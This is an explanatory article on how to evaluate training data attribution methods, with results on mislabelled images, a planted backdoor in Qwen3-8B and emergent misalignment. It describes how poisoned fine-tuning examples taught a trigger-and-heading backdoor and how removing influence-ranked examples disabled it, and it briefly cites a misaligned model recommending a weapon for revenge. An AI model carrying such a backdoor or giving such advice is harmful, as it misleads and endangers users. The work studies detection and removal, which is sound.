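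If an evaluator used exact loss influence as the reference for a method that computed exact logit influence, the correlation would be 0.408, even though neither ranking contains an error. The disagreement over extra weight arises because each image in an average over 20,000 has a weight of 0.00005, so adding 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies. In the last row, though, some of the disagreement may be approximation error, because the paper computed the re-optimisation ranking with the inverse-Hessian formula and a small constant added to the Hessian.

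Two rankings can agree to different degrees in the top 50 and over the full list. One-step and re-optimisation influence are nearly unrelated over the 1,000 candidates, yet they share 38% of their top 50, compared with 5% by chance. An NDCG@50 with binary grades would make them look fairly similar. Removal and a large extra weight correlate much more strongly over the full list, but they still disagree on about 40% of the top 50.

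When the paper varied only the quality of the estimate, not the quantity being estimated, agreement with the exact ranking fell as the change to the model grew. For one-step influence on the loss, a first-order formula worked well for small steps and less well for large ones. For influence on the logit, the formula stayed accurate at every step size because the logit of a logistic regression is linear in the parameters. A better formula can reduce the approximation error, but a better estimate of loss influence would still not measure logit influence.

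The paper also reports the same comparisons on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network, where the results for behaviour and training process were similar. Removal and extra weight gave unrelated rankings this time, with correlations of −0.05 and 0.06. But their signs agreed for only 5% to 11% of the candidates, whereas unrelated scores would agree for about half. One possible reason is that the network had not finished training. Any further optimisation would then move the output in the same direction whichever example changed, and this shared movement could hide the example's own effect.

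### Choosing the behaviour in practice

Exact answers are infeasible to compute for larger models, so the paper planted faulty training data and tested whether attribution methods could find it. In one experiment, it gave wrong labels to about a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained an image classifier on all of them. It then ranked these images by how much they harmed the classifier's behaviour on 5,000 correctly labelled images, and retrained the classifier without the most harmful 10%. LiSSA in the table is an iterative method for computing influence functions.

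| Method | Behaviour | AUPRC | Mislabelled share of the top 10% | Change in accuracy after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss | 0.401 | 0.511 | +0.6 |
| Gradient similarity | Logit | 0.345 | 0.389 | −0.4 |
| Gradient similarity | Hard margin | 0.402 | 0.514 | +0.2 |
| TracIn | Loss | 0.349 | 0.537 | +1.1 |
| TracIn | Logit | 0.602 | 0.831 | +3.2 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 0.468 | 0.704 | +2.2 |
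| LiSSA | Loss | 0.535 | 0.651 | +1.4 |
| LiSSA | Logit | 0.421 | 0.492 | +0.1 |
| LiSSA | Hard margin | 0.587 | 0.781 | +2.2 |

A benchmark that measured only loss would rank LiSSA first on AUPRC and TracIn last, but TracIn ranks first when the logit is used instead. Differences of a point in accuracy mean little here, because each seed had only one retraining run, and accuracy fell more after removing a random 1% of the images (2.6 points) than after removing a random 10% (1.7 points).

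The language-model experiments used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on science questions with multiple-choice answers and written explanations. Of 5,000 training examples, 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation taken from a different question. Measuring the logit or margin of the answer gave an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 for finding the wrong answers, while the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, about the chance level. The explanation loss was better for finding the mismatched explanations. With it, gradient similarity had an AUPRC of 0.596, compared with 0.242 with the answer margin. The loss on the whole response was poor at finding wrong answers, probably because it averages one answer token with all the tokens of the explanation.

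In another of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained to have a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger led to a wrong answer only if the prompt also had a certain heading. The training data included 500 poisoned examples that taught this rule and 500 harmless ones with the trigger under a different heading. Before any examples were removed, the backdoor worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to set it off. For each ranking, the model was then retrained without the top 500 examples.

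| How the ranking was made | Poisoned share of the top 500 | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Representation similarity | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Gradient similarity, answer logit | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, loss on the response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| All poisoned examples, from the known labels | 100% | 5.0% |

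TracIn nearly eliminated the backdoor when it used the answer logit, and barely changed accuracy on clean prompts. When it used the loss on the response, the attack still worked more than half the time on average, though results varied widely between seeds.

The query mattered as much as the measurement method. TracIn's AUPRC was 0.872 when we scored training examples by how much they favoured the wrong answer on prompts with the trigger. Scoring them by how much they favoured the correct answer on those prompts gave 0.061, below the chance level of 0.105, probably because the poisoned examples opposed that answer and so ranked at the bottom. Representation similarity had the same AUPRC for both queries because it doesn't use the answer.

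### Influence on a concept instead of a response

If a developer wants to explain a broad trait such as malice, even a well-chosen response may be too narrow. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on a response with the strength of a concept inside the model:

score(z) = ∇(v · a(query))ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here a(query) denotes the model's activations at one layer, v is a direction in those activations that represents the concept, and ℓ(z) is the loss on training example z. The directions for "evil" and "sycophancy" come from earlier work.

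Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In one case, a user asked about getting revenge, and a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions recommended a weapon but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. They grouped the influential training examples by features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The top groups for ordinary influence functions concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, while those for Concept Influence concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came almost entirely from the bad half of the data.

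The legal examples aren't necessarily a mistake, because the loss covers every word of the response, including the legal phrases, and texts full of legal terms may well have trained the model to write them. But these examples don't explain well why the model was malicious. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top group for Concept Influence had a score nearly 2,000 times that of the top group for influence functions. This ratio compares a change in an activation with a change in a loss, so it isn't evidence that the Concept Influence group was a stronger cause.

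Retraining provides better evidence. Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked examples from four datasets, fine-tuned the model again, and had a language model grade how evil its answers were from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-7B, removal by Concept Influence worked better than removal by ordinary influence functions on every dataset. They also trained on only the top-ranked examples. On the insecure code, the resulting evil score was about ten times that of the full mixed dataset, which was roughly 1. Removing whole groups instead of single examples also favoured Concept Influence.

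The two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical dataset. An evaluator who used ordinary influence functions as the reference would therefore have marked down the method that did better when Kowal and colleagues retrained the model.

The results on real data were more mixed. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. The best filter was the simplest one, which multiplies an example's activations by the concept direction and uses no gradients. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and kept the instruction-following score at 67. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions when they kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little,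 but that difference was within the error bars. The simple filter is good for choosing data, but its scores come from the model before fine-tuning, so they can't show what the model later learned from an example.

### Plausible examples at the top of the list

Developers often judge an attribution method by looking at its first few results. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* shows the top eight training images from several methods for the same generated pictures. For a skateboarding scene, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including CLIP and DINO, two image encoders that rank by visual similarity alone.

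The paper then tested the rankings by retraining. For each of 20 generated pictures, it removed the top 2% of a method's list, retrained the generator without any of the removed images, and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. The table shows how well the similarity between old and new pictures separates this removal from random removal. A score of 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. TID is the gradient-based teacher from which the student TIDE learns.

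| Method | Uses the generator | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | No | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | No | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | Yes | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| TID | Yes | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

On CIFAR-10, D-TRAK's list for a generated car was the least convincing, with boats, aircraft and a dog among the top eight images. Yet across all the queries, removing its choices changed the pictures at least as much as removing CLIP's or DINO's. The encoders were at a small disadvantage because they tended to pick the same images for several queries, so CLIP removed 26% of the CIFAR-10 images in total and TID removed 31%.

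On MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday scenes, DINO did about as well as DAS. A generator probably learns to draw skateboarders from pictures of skateboarders, so a list of similar images can contain many real causes. A sensible-looking list could therefore come from a method that tracks what the model learned, one that matches appearance, or one that does some of both.

A ranking can also be nearly perfect at the top and poor further down. In the experiment with mislabelled images, 99.5% of the top 1% ranked by gradient similarity with the logit were mislabelled, but only 38.9% of the top 10% were. Removing the top 10% did not improve accuracy.

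When *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* repeated the backdoor experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity had a higher AUPRC than TracIn with the answer logit (0.626 compared with 0.464), though similarity's result varied a lot between seeds. On Qwen3-8B, the paper added information about the answer in the query and in each training example to the similarity score, which raised its AUPRC for wrong answers from 0.100 to 0.984. The activations were the same in both cases, so plain similarity had scored poorly because it lacked information about the behaviour.

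### Validating a proxy by what it predicts

Researchers can reasonably defend a proxy that doesn't measure the true effect of each example if its scores reliably predict the outcome of interest. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested whether two proxies do this. They wanted to find which layers of a language model give the most useful influence scores without fine-tuning a new model to check each option.

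One proxy was the cancellation effect, which earlier researchers had used to choose layers. It is the total size of the training examples' gradients for a layer, divided by the size of the layer's change. If two examples push a parameter by 3 and −2.9, the pushes total 5.9 but move it by 0.1, so the ratio is 59. If both push in the same direction, the ratio is 1. The earlier researchers argued that layers with high ratios give misleading scores and recommended using the first layer, which holds the word embeddings.

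The other proxy was a new measure, the noise detection rate, which depends on where known noisy examples fall in a method's ranking. Vitel and Chhabra added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks and fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then removed the 30% of examples that looked most harmful, fine-tuned again and measured test accuracy, with ten seeds per configuration. They report that the noise detection rate predicted this accuracy better than the cancellation effect, which was unreliable when they removed many examples. Middle attention layers gave better influence scores than the embedding layer.

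The table of mislabelled images allows a rough check on different data. Across its nine combinations of method and behaviour, the mislabelled share of the top 10% has a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the change in accuracy after removing that 10%. The correlation is 0.78 for AUPRC, which covers the whole ranking. So detecting noise predicts the benefit of filtering, and here it predicts it best when the proxy and the removal use the same cutoff. The link is weaker for smaller removals, with a correlation of 0.73 when both use the top 5%.

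The backdoor experiment shows that agreement with the proxy can rise with little or no effect on the model's behaviour, both when agreement is low and when it is high. Raising the share of removed examples that were poisoned from 10.5% to 22.3% made almost no difference to the attack, presumably because enough poisoned examples remained for the model to learn the rule. Raising it from 74.7% to 84.3% made no difference either, because the attack had already stopped working.

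Vitel and Chhabra's result supports using noise detection to choose a filter for similar tasks. The result covers artificial noise, fine-tuning and average accuracy on a test set. Real datasets also contain harmful examples with correct labels, and nobody has a list of them, so their detection rate can't be computed. Average accuracy is also weak evidence about single outputs, because a filter can improve a model by removing thousands of bad labels without identifying which document led to a particular answer.

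### The evidence an explanation needs

TracIn's result on the Qwen3-8B backdoor is a well-supported explanation of a specific behaviour, the logit of the wrong answer on prompts with the trigger. The reference fits this behaviour because the poisoned examples taught the model that answer. Removing TracIn's top-ranked examples from the training data nearly eliminated the backdoor, and TracIn did much better than representation similarity.

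Nobody planted the documents behind the chatbot's advice about the medicine, so the developer would have to produce this evidence herself. She would first choose what to explain, for instance the probability of the dangerous dose rather than the loss on the whole response, which also depends on tone and formatting. She would then check the method against retraining experiments that measure the same probability, on a smaller model if necessary. Finally, she would write down how far she expects the probability to fall without the method's top-ranked documents, then remove them and retrain the chatbot.

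She would also repeat the removal with the same number of random documents, and with the documents a text search ranks highest. If removing the search results lowers the probability just as much, both lists may contain real causes, but she could have found them with the text search alone.
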